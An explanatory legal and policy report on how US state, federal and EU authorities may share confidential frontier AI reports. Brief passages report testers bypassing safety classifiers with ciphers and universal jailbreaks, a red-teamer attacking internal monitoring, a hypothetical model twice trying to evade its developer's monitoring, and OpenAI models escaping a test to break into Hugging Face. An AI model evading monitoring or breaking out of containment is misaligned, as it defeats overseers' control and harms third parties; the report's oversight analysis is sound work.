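# Sharing confidential frontier AI reports between agencies and across borders

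## What the confidential reports are and who receives them

Companies that develop the most capable AI models now send governments confidential reports about them. Some describe accidents, others set out the dangers a company has found in a model, and a few concern models that nobody outside the company can use. California and the European Union require such reports by law, and New York and Illinois will from 1 January 2027. The US and UK governments also run testing institutes, which examine models and safeguards when a company agrees.

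Each arrangement has its own receiving body, so an emergency office in Sacramento, a regulator in Brussels and an institute in London can hold different documents about the same model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as a division of labour. Because the companies have the expertise, they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies verify their claims. To do this, a public body needs something to compare the claims with, and the useful comparison may be in another authority's files.

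### Four kinds of document

An internal-use summary is a developer's account of the catastrophic risks from using its own models inside the company. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires these summaries for frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and if the incident would result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must file the summaries with California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. Cal OES accepts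 filings through the secure portal on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

SB 53 requires only "a summary of any assessment" of the risk and does not list what the summary must contain. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for developers' disclosures. Cal OES therefore receives a summary of whatever the company chose to assess, and SB 53 gives it no express power to demand the full assessment.

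The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes the same duty, but the summaries go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (the DFS office), which must agree to any schedule other than quarterly. Illinois followed in July 2026. Its summaries will go to the state's emergency management agency, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm publication comparing the three laws.

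Incident reports cover things that have already gone wrong. In the three states, every developer of a frontier model must file them, whatever its revenue, and members of the public may file them too. The state forms are short, covering the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved internal use. Serious incident reports under the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU AI Act (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) are longer and also cover the chain of events, the harm, the company's response and, eventually, a root cause analysis.

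| Regime | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Cal OES | 15 days after discovery | In force |
| New York | DFS office | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has grounds to believe, that an incident has occurred | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency and state Attorney General | 72 hours after the developer has grounds to believe that an incident has occurred | Starts 1 January 2027 |
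| EU Code of Practice | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm | In force |

Where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The first authority to hear of an emergency may therefore be a police force rather than any of these recipients. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, interprets the New York law as requiring the 72-hour report in addition to the 24-hour one.

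The definitions also differ. If someone steals a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model) and nobody is hurt, the theft is not a critical safety incident in California, because that part of the definition requires death or bodily injury. The EU Code calls for a report within five days when a serious cybersecurity breach involves the removal of weights. EU regulators could therefore have a report of a theft that California has no official record of.

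The documents that developers prepare under the AI Act are the fullest of the four kinds. They go to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four legal duties for developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Developers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Code of Practice offers one way to meet these duties, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page explains that signing it is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not listed as a signatory. A company that does not sign still has the legal duties and must show compliance by other means.

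Signatories write a Model Report for each model, or one for several related models, and give the AI Office access by the time they put the model on the market. The report describes the model's design and abilities, explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, and states the conditions under which that justification would fail. It also contains all evaluation results relevant to those risks, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a description of the security measures around the model. Companies generally update the report for their most capable models every six months. The AI Office can ask for more, including a detailed description of the architecture. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had enforcement powers. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists requests for information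 and access to models among them.

In voluntary government testing, a company gives a public body access to its systems, and the public body writes up the results. The two most important such bodies here are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The government testers found several ways past them, including requests in cipher and "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's restrictions across many subjects. The companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

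Such results can reveal more than anything a company must file, but getting them depends on the company's goodwill. A company that expects an institute to share its test results more widely than agreed can refuse the next test, so the institute has reason to withhold findings even where no law stops it from sharing them.

### Why internal use is a special case

When a company releases a model, customers run into its faults, outside researchers probe it, and an authority that distrusts the company's description can sign up as a user and test the model itself. None of this is possible with a model that runs only inside the company.

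Charnock and colleagues focus on the use of such models for what they call privileged tasks, which include AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models, and safety research. A faulty or compromised model doing these tasks could distort safety findings, introduce weaknesses into code, or corrupt its successors' training data. To show that internal use is already considerable, they cite Anthropic's disclosures that its Mythos Preview model was widely used internally late in its development and that staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from it.

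The EU's Model Report is fuller than the summaries required by the state laws, but the Code requires one only when a company puts a model on the market, so a model kept inside the company needs none. The AI Office may still learn something about such a model, because the report on a released model must describe how the company has used that model to develop or evaluate others, and must outline the techniques planned for the next six months, including the use of other AI models. The state summaries are the thinnest of the four documents, but they cover internal use whether or not the company ever releases the model, so they may be all an authority has on an unreleased model.

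Evidence can also come out in ways that no authority controls. Employees who assess or manage these risks may report to the California Attorney General or a federal authority, and SB 53 protects them from retaliation. Companies also sometimes give outsiders access. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a private evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. Separately, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not found itself, which is a fair argument for outside access.

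What, then, should a report on internal use contain? Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies this, Charnock and colleagues point out, and they propose a list of questions under four headings. On capabilities, a developer would explain how its internal models differ from its public ones and what share of its computing for running models goes to them. On usage, it would state which tasks the models perform and whether they typically work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. On safety mitigations, it would describe its monitoring and its attempts to defeat that monitoring. The governance questions cover prohibited uses and who has access. For companies that balk at the full list, four items take priority:

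- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
- how far the internal models' abilities diverge from those of public models in relevant areas;
- what safety mitigations are in place;
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and by what method.

They suggest a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's internal use changes significantly.

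Cal OES staff could use this list now to check what a summary leaves out, but not whether the answers are true. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check, though they think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written record would later expose the company. That argument is stronger for published documents, because anyone can compare a public framework with later events, while only the office that holds a confidential summary can compare it with them. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

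A competitor that learned of a sudden shift of computing towards internal models could infer that a new model is on the way and speed up its own work. A precise description of the monitoring would help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, to avoid it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose keeping such details out of public reports and giving them only to regulators or trusted evaluators. This makes sharing the confidential reports difficult, because the details a second authority would most want to see are those the first has most reason to guard.

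### What limits sharing

SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law. The Legislature's stated reason is that disclosure to the public could threaten safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason hardly applies to sharing them with another agency that would help with the response. CalMatters (2025) reported that the contents of incident reports will go to legislators and the governor instead of the public, possibly without material that companies call trade secrets. However, the statute permits officials to pass the reports on but does not require them to.

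When an agency sends a report to another state or country, the recipient has its own public records law, and the sender's exemption may not apply there. New York's law extends its exemption to reports that the DFS office shares with other government bodies, but it can override only New York's own disclosure rules.

Limits on sharing between authorities come from four sources, the most obvious of which is statute. A public body usually needs a legal gateway, a provision that permits disclosure, before it can share confidential information. These gateways can be narrow. California's covers incident reports but does not mention internal-use summaries, while New York's covers both. A statute may also restrict who inside the receiving office can read a report. California limits access to staff with a specific need to know.

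Confidentiality duties can also come from contracts, which matter most for voluntary testing. An institute that promised a company to keep its findings confidential must do so even if no statute mentions them. A federal contract could also, in principle, remove a developer's duty to file a report with California, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body.

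Secrecy classification is decided by a government rather than the company. Once officials classify information on national security grounds, only people with the right clearance may see it. Classification could easily apply to a test of whether a model helps with nuclear weapons, since the testers may need secret knowledge to judge the answers. It also affects what companies can file abroad. Signatories of the EU Code must give the AI Office unredacted Model Reports, except where national security laws require redactions, and for an American developer those laws include American ones.

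Trade secret law protects information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it, provided that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The protection covers the information itself, so an official who paraphrases a training method may do as much damage as one who forwards the document. The states leave officials some discretion. California's must "strongly consider" trade secrets before they transmit an incident report, and New York's may consider them.

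The remedy for a limit on sharing depends on where the limit comes from. A developer can give a waiver, which is its written consent for one authority to pass its information to another. This normally resolves objections based on contract or trade secrets. But a developer cannot declassify information, and its consent cannot give an authority a power to share that a statute withholds, unless the statute makes consent a ground for sharing.

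### Questions to answer before passing a report on

An official who holds one of these reports, and has a request for it from elsewhere, needs answers to five questions.

1. Under what power did the authority obtain the report? A compulsory filing comes with the limits of its statute, and a voluntary one with the limits of the agreement. The same evaluation may carry different restrictions in two offices if a company filed it with one and lent it to the other.
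2. For what purpose did the authority obtain it? A law that collects reports to monitor catastrophic risk may not allow their use in, say, a consumer protection case against the same company.
3. Who may receive it? Some gateways list the permitted recipients. California's list includes the federal government but no foreign authority.
4. On what terms? The official needs to know who will read the report, how the recipient will store it, and whether the recipient's own public records law could force it into the open. Authorities that exchange reports regularly can settle this in advance through a confidentiality arrangement, an agreement to protect what they receive from each other.
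5. May the recipient share it again? Such onward sharing can put a report in the hands of a body that the developer never dealt with and the first authority never assessed. If the terms do not cover it, the recipient may not know whether it can even warn a third agency about what it has read.

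## Sharing between the EU AI Office and national authorities

Within the EU, a single statute, the AI Act, governs both the authority that holds a report and the authority that wants it. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning the products that companies build on such models. An authority investigating a recruitment tool may find that the tool's faults come from the underlying model and that the evidence is in the AI Office's files. Those files are growing. The AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

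The Act's confidentiality rules neither forbid nor require the AI Office to share such documents with a national authority. The main provision that lets a national authority insist on an answer covers only high-risk systems, a legal category that includes hiring tools, and it will be of little use before December 2027.

### The duty of confidentiality

Article 78(1) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain in their work. They must protect intellectual property and trade secrets, enforcement of the Act (inspections and audits, for example), public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. A document that a developer volunteers gets the same protection as one that the AI Office demanded, provided the Office obtained it in carrying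 out its tasks. The only exception in this paragraph is for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, such as whistleblowing in the public interest.

Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and they must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The AI Office may therefore no longer have the documents from a closed case when someone requests them.

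Paragraph 3 requires authorities to consult before disclosing information they have exchanged in confidence. They must consult the national authority that supplied the information and the organisation using the AI system. This applies only where police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use certain high-risk systems and disclosure would jeopardise public and national security. A request for a Model Report will rarely meet those conditions. The paragraph also gives the AI Office no right to be consulted about documents it has sent out. If the AI Office wants to be consulted before a recipient passes a report on, it should set that condition when it sends the report.

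Paragraph 4 matters most for sharing. The first three paragraphs "shall not affect the rights or obligations" of the Commission, member states and their authorities to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. An AI Office official who rejects a valid request from a national authority solely because the document contains trade secrets has therefore misapplied the Act. (Exchanges with regulators outside the EU fall under paragraph 5, which requires a confidentiality arrangement.)

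However, paragraph 4 only preserves existing rights and obligations and creates no new ones. It removes an objection to sharing, but the official still has to find a provision elsewhere in the Act that permits it.

### Can trade secrets block scrutiny?

Some lawyers see Article 78 as a much bigger obstacle. The Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, a post on the University of Oxford law faculty's blog, that it lets companies use trade secrecy to obstruct regulators. Gauci says regulators must show that disclosure is "strictly necessary", which the Act does not define, while a company need only assert that something is secret. Authorities then have to go to court to see the evidence, and companies can redact or withhold documents in the meantime. Gauci also objects that the Act does not distinguish publishing a secret from showing it to a regulator in confidence.

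Article 78 does not support most of this. Its duties of confidentiality fall on authorities and others who apply the Act, and it does not entitle a company to refuse a request. The phrase "strictly necessary" limits what an authority may ask for, and sets no test for passing information from one authority to another. Gauci does not discuss paragraph 4, which answers the objection about confidential disclosure quite directly by treating exchanges between authorities differently from public disclosure. Gauci also quotes Article 78 as requiring that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but those words do not appear in it. The Act's stated reason for the duty, in Recital 167, is to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities.

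Part of the criticism is still valid. Article 78 contains no procedure for settling disputes over whether something is a trade secret, and no deadline for a company to justify its claim. Gauci proposes a deadline of 30 days, after which the regulator would automatically see the material in a secure setting. Gauci also cites *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a February 2025 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a supervisory authority or court, rather than the company, must weigh trade secrecy against a person's right of access under data protection law, case by case. Gauci treats the judgment as contradicting Article 78, but a court could just as well apply the same reasoning when interpreting that article.

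The AI Office has also gained stronger powers since Gauci wrote. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, lets the Office issue binding demands for information about the AI systems it supervises and inspect business premises in the EU. The Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that resists. These powers help it obtain evidence, but a national authority still needs its own legal gateway to see that evidence.

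### A request, step by step

The main legal route for this sharing is Article 75(3) of the EU AI Act. It applies when a market surveillance authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the general-purpose model inside it. The Omnibus rewrote much of Article 75 but did not change this paragraph.

Suppose a national authority is investigating a tool that ranks job applicants in March 2028. A small software company launched the tool in January, using a model from an unrelated American developer. Applicants have found that they can raise their ranking by hiding instructions to the model in their CVs. The authority suspects the tool is too easy to manipulate, and wants to know whether the American developer's own tests had revealed the weakness.

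1. **Check who supervises the tool.** The Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive competence over most systems whose provider also developed the model, or belongs to the same corporate group. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates this change from 2 August 2026. Here the two companies are unrelated, so the case belongs to the national authority.
2. **Confirm that the tool is high-risk.** Hiring tools are on the Act's list. The launch date matters too, because a tool already on the market before 2 December 2027 escapes the high-risk rules unless its design later changes significantly.
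3. **Try the other sources first.** The authority must have made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information. It should begin with the software company, which needs a written agreement with the developer covering the information required to comply with the Act. Then it should ask the developer, and keep a record of both replies.
4. **Write the reasoned request.** Article 75(3) prescribes no form. A sensible request would identify the investigation, list the efforts already made and explain what each missing item would help to prove. Asking for the results of tests with hidden instructions, on the version of the model that the tool uses, is more likely to succeed than asking for the whole Model Report.
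5. **Wait for the reply.** The AI Office must respond without delay and within 30 days at most, with whatever it considers relevant to deciding whether the tool breaks the rules. The Act describes the request as a means of enforcing access, which suggests that the AI Office should go to the developer for anything missing from its own files. Thirty days is not long for that.
6. **Protect what arrives.** Article 78 now binds the national authority as well. It should record why it needs each document, restrict access, and delete the material once the purpose has passed.

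In a case like this, the information may soon be shared further. Under Article 77, as amended by the Omnibus, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain information that a market surveillance authority holds under the Act if they need it for their mandate. An equality body investigating discrimination in hiring might therefore request the file, including material from the AI Office. Article 77 contains no express exception for that material, so the AI Office should expect such requests when it decides what to send and on what terms.

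### Where the request can fail

The first obstacle is that the high-risk rules have been postponed. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Until then, an authority has no high-risk duties to enforce, and so hardly any investigations that could support a request. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply if they were already on the market.

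Article 75(3) is also limited to investigations of high-risk AI systems. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI already apply, but a national authority investigating a breach of them cannot use the article unless the system is high-risk. Nor can an authority use it simply because it has learned that a model may help people make weapons.

Even in a qualifying case, the AI Office decides what is relevant. The test is about whether the particular system complies, so the AI Office could send two pages on hidden instructions and withhold the rest of a long Model Report. That would be reasonable for a recruitment tool. But the national authority cannot easily challenge the selection, because it does not know what else is in the file. Article 75(3) provides no appeal, though it does apply the EU's general procedure for mutual assistance between market surveillance authorities, with the necessary changes.

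A model used only inside a company is the hardest case. There is usually no product for a national authority to investigate. If the company did use the model for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking its employees, it would have developed both the model and the system, so only the AI Office would supervise the system, except in fields such as critical infrastructure, law enforcement, the courts and some financial services. Outside those fields, Article 75(3) gives a national authority practically no access to information about internal use.

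The Omnibus created a different procedure for systems that the AI Office supervises exclusively. A national authority with well-founded suspicions can ask the AI Office to assess the matter. Within four months, the AI Office must either announce that it will use its powers or explain why it will not. If it proceeds, it must keep the member state's contact point informed "without disclosing any confidential information", so the national authority learns how the case is going but does not get the evidence.

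### When the AI Office shares without a request

The Omnibus also requires the AI Office to send some information unasked. These duties all concern the AI systems that it supervises exclusively.

| Event | What the AI Office must send | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| A provider reports a serious incident involving a high-risk system | The relevant information, promptly | Authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based |
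| The AI Office requests information from a company | A copy of the request | Authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based |
| The AI Office plans an inspection | Advance notice | Authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based |
| The AI Office monitors compliance with help from outside experts or national staff | Information obtained through the monitoring | Relevant national authorities |
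| The AI Office intends to restrict or withdraw a system | Notice of its intention | Authority responsible for the market concerned |

The duty to share monitoring results is the broadest, because it covers the information itself and may benefit several countries. A copy of an information request is of limited use because the company's answer need not be shared, but it shows a national authority that the AI Office is looking into something and what it has asked for.

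None of these duties covers a Model Report, or an incident report about a model as opposed to a system. For incidents, a national authority may be able to get the report from the developer. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the requirement that developers report to the AI Office "and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities". *Recital 115* refers to both recipients without that qualification. The meaning of "as appropriate" is open to dispute, but a national authority should at least ask the developer whether it has filed a report nationally.

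A separate reporting duty applies to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes it as an early warning system for market surveillance authorities. After a single event, the AI Office could therefore receive a report about the model and a national authority could receive one about the product, with different authors and facts.

Articles 75 and 78 do not prohibit the AI Office from sending a report about a model on its own initiative, and Article 78(4) specifically mentions warnings. The safer reading is that the Office may share what a national authority needs to carry out its tasks under the Act. The case for sharing is strongest for a warning about a specific danger and weakest for routine copies of every Model Report, because it is hard to justify giving a trade secret to an authority that has no current use for it.

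Rules on how information may be used also limit sharing. Authorities may use information that the AI Office collects with its new powers over AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (the Omnibus) describe a similar limit between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Information obtained under one law may support enforcement of the other only if the company agrees, which it can do through a waiver.

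### What the AI Board and the scientific panel may see

The AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states, has limited rights to information. When national authorities suspect that a general-purpose system used for a high-risk purpose breaks the rules, they must cooperate with the AI Office on an evaluation and inform the Board. The Board therefore learns that a case exists, but Articles 75 and 78 give its members no right to the developer's documents.

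Under Article 91 of the Act, the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can ask the Commission to request information from a model developer when the panel needs it for its work. Member states can also call on the panel's experts for help. An expert who has seen a developer's file while working for the AI Office could therefore later advise a national authority, and would still be bound by Article 78. The expert can use their general expertise there, but should not pass on the file's contents unless the AI Office has authorised it.

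The AI Office can also inform these bodies through briefings. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the Office presented an overview of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum. The chairs of the Board and the panel took part in the meeting. Because the Forum includes people from companies and campaign groups, a briefing there can convey trends but is not suitable for sharing a confidential report.

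### Does the Act reach unreleased models?

All of this assumes the AI Office has a report to share. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act requires a report for a model that a company never releases.

The disagreement begins with two legal terms, "placing on the market" and "putting into service". The Act covers general-purpose models that a company places on the EU market. It covers AI systems that a company either places on the market or puts into service, and putting into service includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the Union. Three provisions narrow this coverage. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development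 before a model reaches the market or a system is put into service.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats whether the Act covers internal deployment as an open question but makes a case that it does. A company that makes a system available to its own staff in the Union has arguably put it into service. On this view, the Act does not cover testing before internal use, but it covers the use itself unless the model or system exists solely for scientific research. The argument is strongest for a company with staff in Europe. If a developer runs the system only in California, the Act would have to apply for another reason, such as someone using the system's output in the Union.

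The argument also has to extend from systems to models, because the duties to assess systemic risks and report incidents apply to models. Under Recital 97, if a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. But the recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that sorts office email is easy to exclude, but it is much harder to argue that writing training code for the company's next commercial model is inessential.

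The Code of Practice does not settle whether a model that stays inside the company is covered. Recital (a) of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits signatories to managing risks throughout a model's life, including before release. That helps with models a company plans to release, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for six months before releasing it. But Pistillo cautions against confusing when duties begin with whether a model that is kept internal is covered at all.

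In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the German think tank cep, argues instead that the incident probably fell outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release and the duty to report relates to models on the market.

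*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. For that model alone, cep's reading fits the wording of the exemption well. But "broadest" implies that other models played a part, and if any of them was already on the market, its involvement could trigger the duty to report. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house falls outside the Act.

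The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. Hugging Face's servers were part of the real world, but OpenAI had not chosen to run a test on them. Lawmakers and legal experts are now debating whether the Act needs an amendment. A company's report does not resolve how the exemption applies, because the company may have filed it as a precaution. After OpenAI reported a separate incident involving a German wiki, The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* observed that nobody had explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy.

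A broad reading of the Act would give the AI Office a firmer basis for demanding evidence about unreleased models. It would help national authorities less. They could ask the AI Office to assess a suspected breach involving an internal system, and would learn within four months whether it intended to act, but they would still have no right to the file. Under a narrow reading, they could only send the AI Office what they know, and it would have no deadline for replying.

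## Sharing among US states and with Washington

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models comparable to the EU's AI Act, so which AI reports a state office may send to other authorities depends on that state's own law. New York's office may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to almost any public body. California and Illinois expressly allow their offices to send incident reports to the federal government and to their own state's institutions, but neither law has a provision on sending the summaries.

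If a company files the same summary in all three states, the New York copy is therefore the easiest to share. But New York may not have a copy. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act in 2026, covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If a company builds and runs an unreleased model entirely in California, Cal OES may hold the only summary.

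### The three clauses compared

California's sharing clause is section 22757.13(e) of the Business and Professions Code, which the legal website CounselStack reproduces. New York's is subdivision 5 of the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). Illinois's is section 15(e) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, which began as Senate Bill 315.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
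|---|---|---|---|
| Who may send | Cal OES or the Attorney General | DFS office | Emergency management agency or the Attorney General |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal-use summaries | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Reports from employees | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Permitted recipients | Legislature, Governor, federal government, "appropriate state agencies" | "Other governmental entities" | General Assembly, Governor, federal government, "appropriate State agencies" |
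| Trade secret and security risks | Sender must "strongly consider" them | Sender may consider them | Sender must "strongly consider" them |
| Who may see reports on internal use | Personnel with a specific need to know | Personnel authorized to know | Personnel with a specific need to know |

All three clauses use "may", so an office can turn down every request without breaking its own law. New York comes closest to imposing a duty, because its office must consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General. For other recipients, the law lists factors the office may weigh, including the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate.

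New York's clause lets the office send reports to other entities "at their discretion", which could mean that the recipients decide. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a commentary on the Act, changes this to "at its discretion", meaning the office's. The drafters surely intended this, since the listed factors are ones a sender would weigh.

The difference between New York's and California's sharing clauses looks deliberate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments aligned the RAISE Act with California's law. Much of section 1422 repeats California's wording, including the four items in an incident report, but the sharing clause adds the summaries and widens the range of recipients.

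Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's bill on 6 July 2026. The Springfield Business Journal reported that it was modeled on the California and New York laws and furthered a push for a national framework led by the states. Like New York's law, it requires large developers to register a contact person for inquiries from the agency or "other governmental entities". For sharing reports, however, it follows California's narrower clause and drops employee reports from it. The clause does little to help states see each other's evidence, which they will need to do if they want to build a national framework together.

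### May California share a summary?

Cal OES officials could read the omission of internal-use summaries in two ways.

On a restrictive reading, they may not share the internal-use summaries. Subdivision (e) permits sharing incident reports and employee reports. The next subdivision exempts both of these and the internal-use summaries from the public records law. The Legislature clearly had the summaries in mind when it wrote these rules, and courts often infer that a list of permitted things excludes anything not on it. The need-to-know limit also supports this reading, since Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to restrict access to reports on internal use.

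On a permissive reading, subdivision (e) does not rule out sharing that it doesn't mention. Section 22757.13 does not prohibit sharing a summary with another public body and sets no penalty for doing so. The need-to-know limit refers to "personnel" without requiring them to work for Cal OES, so a CAISI scientist who is testing the same company's models might qualify. Under California's public records law, an agency can also give an exempt record to another governmental agency without losing the exemption, if the recipient agrees to keep the record confidential.

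The Illinois law offers a little support for each reading. Its legislators could have copied New York's reference to summaries and did not, which suggests they left it out deliberately. But the law also requires the Attorney General to restrict access to reports on internal use, although companies send their summaries only to the emergency management agency. The legislators may have assumed that the agency would share the summaries with the Attorney General. They may equally have meant incident reports involving internal use, which the Attorney General receives directly.

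The restrictive reading is more convincing for routine sharing, because it explains why two neighboring lists differ. The permissive reading is more plausible when Cal OES needs help with its own work. Suppose a summary claims that a model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, and nobody in the office can judge whether that is true. Cal OES could argue that a federal biologist who reviews the page containing that claim for the office has a specific need to know. Giving CAISI the whole summary to keep for its own purposes would be harder to justify. An official who wants to do that should ask the developer for a waiver and get legal advice on whether the developer's consent is enough.

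If the restrictive reading is correct, a company's summary has to stay in California, but the California Attorney General may send an employee's report to Washington, even though that report might describe the use of an unreleased model in far more detail.

The Legislature could fix this by adding the summaries to subdivision (e), and it may soon have a suitable bill for doing so. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development and make automated AI research more transparent. If legislators adopt them, California will hold much more evidence about unreleased models, and the gap in its sharing clause will matter more.

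### Are other states' agencies "appropriate state agencies"?

California may send incident reports to "appropriate state agencies". If this includes agencies in other states, Cal OES could send an incident report directly to New York.

The phrase more naturally means California's own agencies. It appears in a list with "the Legislature" and "the Governor", which are plainly California's, and a legislature that wanted to include other states could easily have said so. There are reasonable arguments for a broader reading. The same section uses "the State of California" where the meaning has to be specific, and "appropriate" could describe an agency's job rather than its location. A broader reading also fits the purpose of incident reporting, because a model that escapes from a company in San Francisco may cause harm in Chicago. But an official would be taking a risk by relying on these arguments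 alone.

Illinois's wording is less ambiguous. Its law capitalizes "State" when it means Illinois, as in "the State of Illinois" and "in this State", and permits sharing with "appropriate State agencies". The registration section shows that the drafters could have used a broader phrase.

An official in either state can still warn another state indirectly. Both laws allow officials to send incident reports to the federal government, which might then alert the other state if federal secrecy law permits. In an emergency, the developer may be able to warn that state faster. It must alert an appropriate authority with jurisdiction within 24 hours, and neither law requires that authority to be in the state where the developer files its reports.

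### One summary filed in two states

Suppose a developer's staff in San Francisco and New York use an unreleased model to write training code. In April 2027 the company files the same summary with Cal OES and the DFS office. In it, the company reports that the model twice tried to get around the company's monitoring, but concludes that the risk of catastrophe is low. Officials in both states doubt that conclusion. Each office wants to send its copy to the other, to CAISI and to the EU's AI Office.

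| Sender | To the other state's office | To CAISI | To the EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Unclear, probably not permitted | Unclear | Unclear, probably not permitted |
| DFS office | Permitted | Permitted | Probably permitted |

Neither law expressly forbids any of these six transfers.

Cal OES has its strongest case for sharing summaries with CAISI, because California's list of recipients includes the federal government. The only difficulty is that the list of documents does not include summaries. Sharing with New York raises the same difficulty and probably a second, since "state agencies" likely means California's. The list of recipients does not include the AI Office under any interpretation, so Cal OES would have to argue that this list does not limit it at all.

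The DFS office has a much easier task. Cal OES and CAISI are governmental entities in the ordinary sense. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which exercises governmental powers although it is not a national government, and the RAISE Act does not define "governmental entity" more narrowly.

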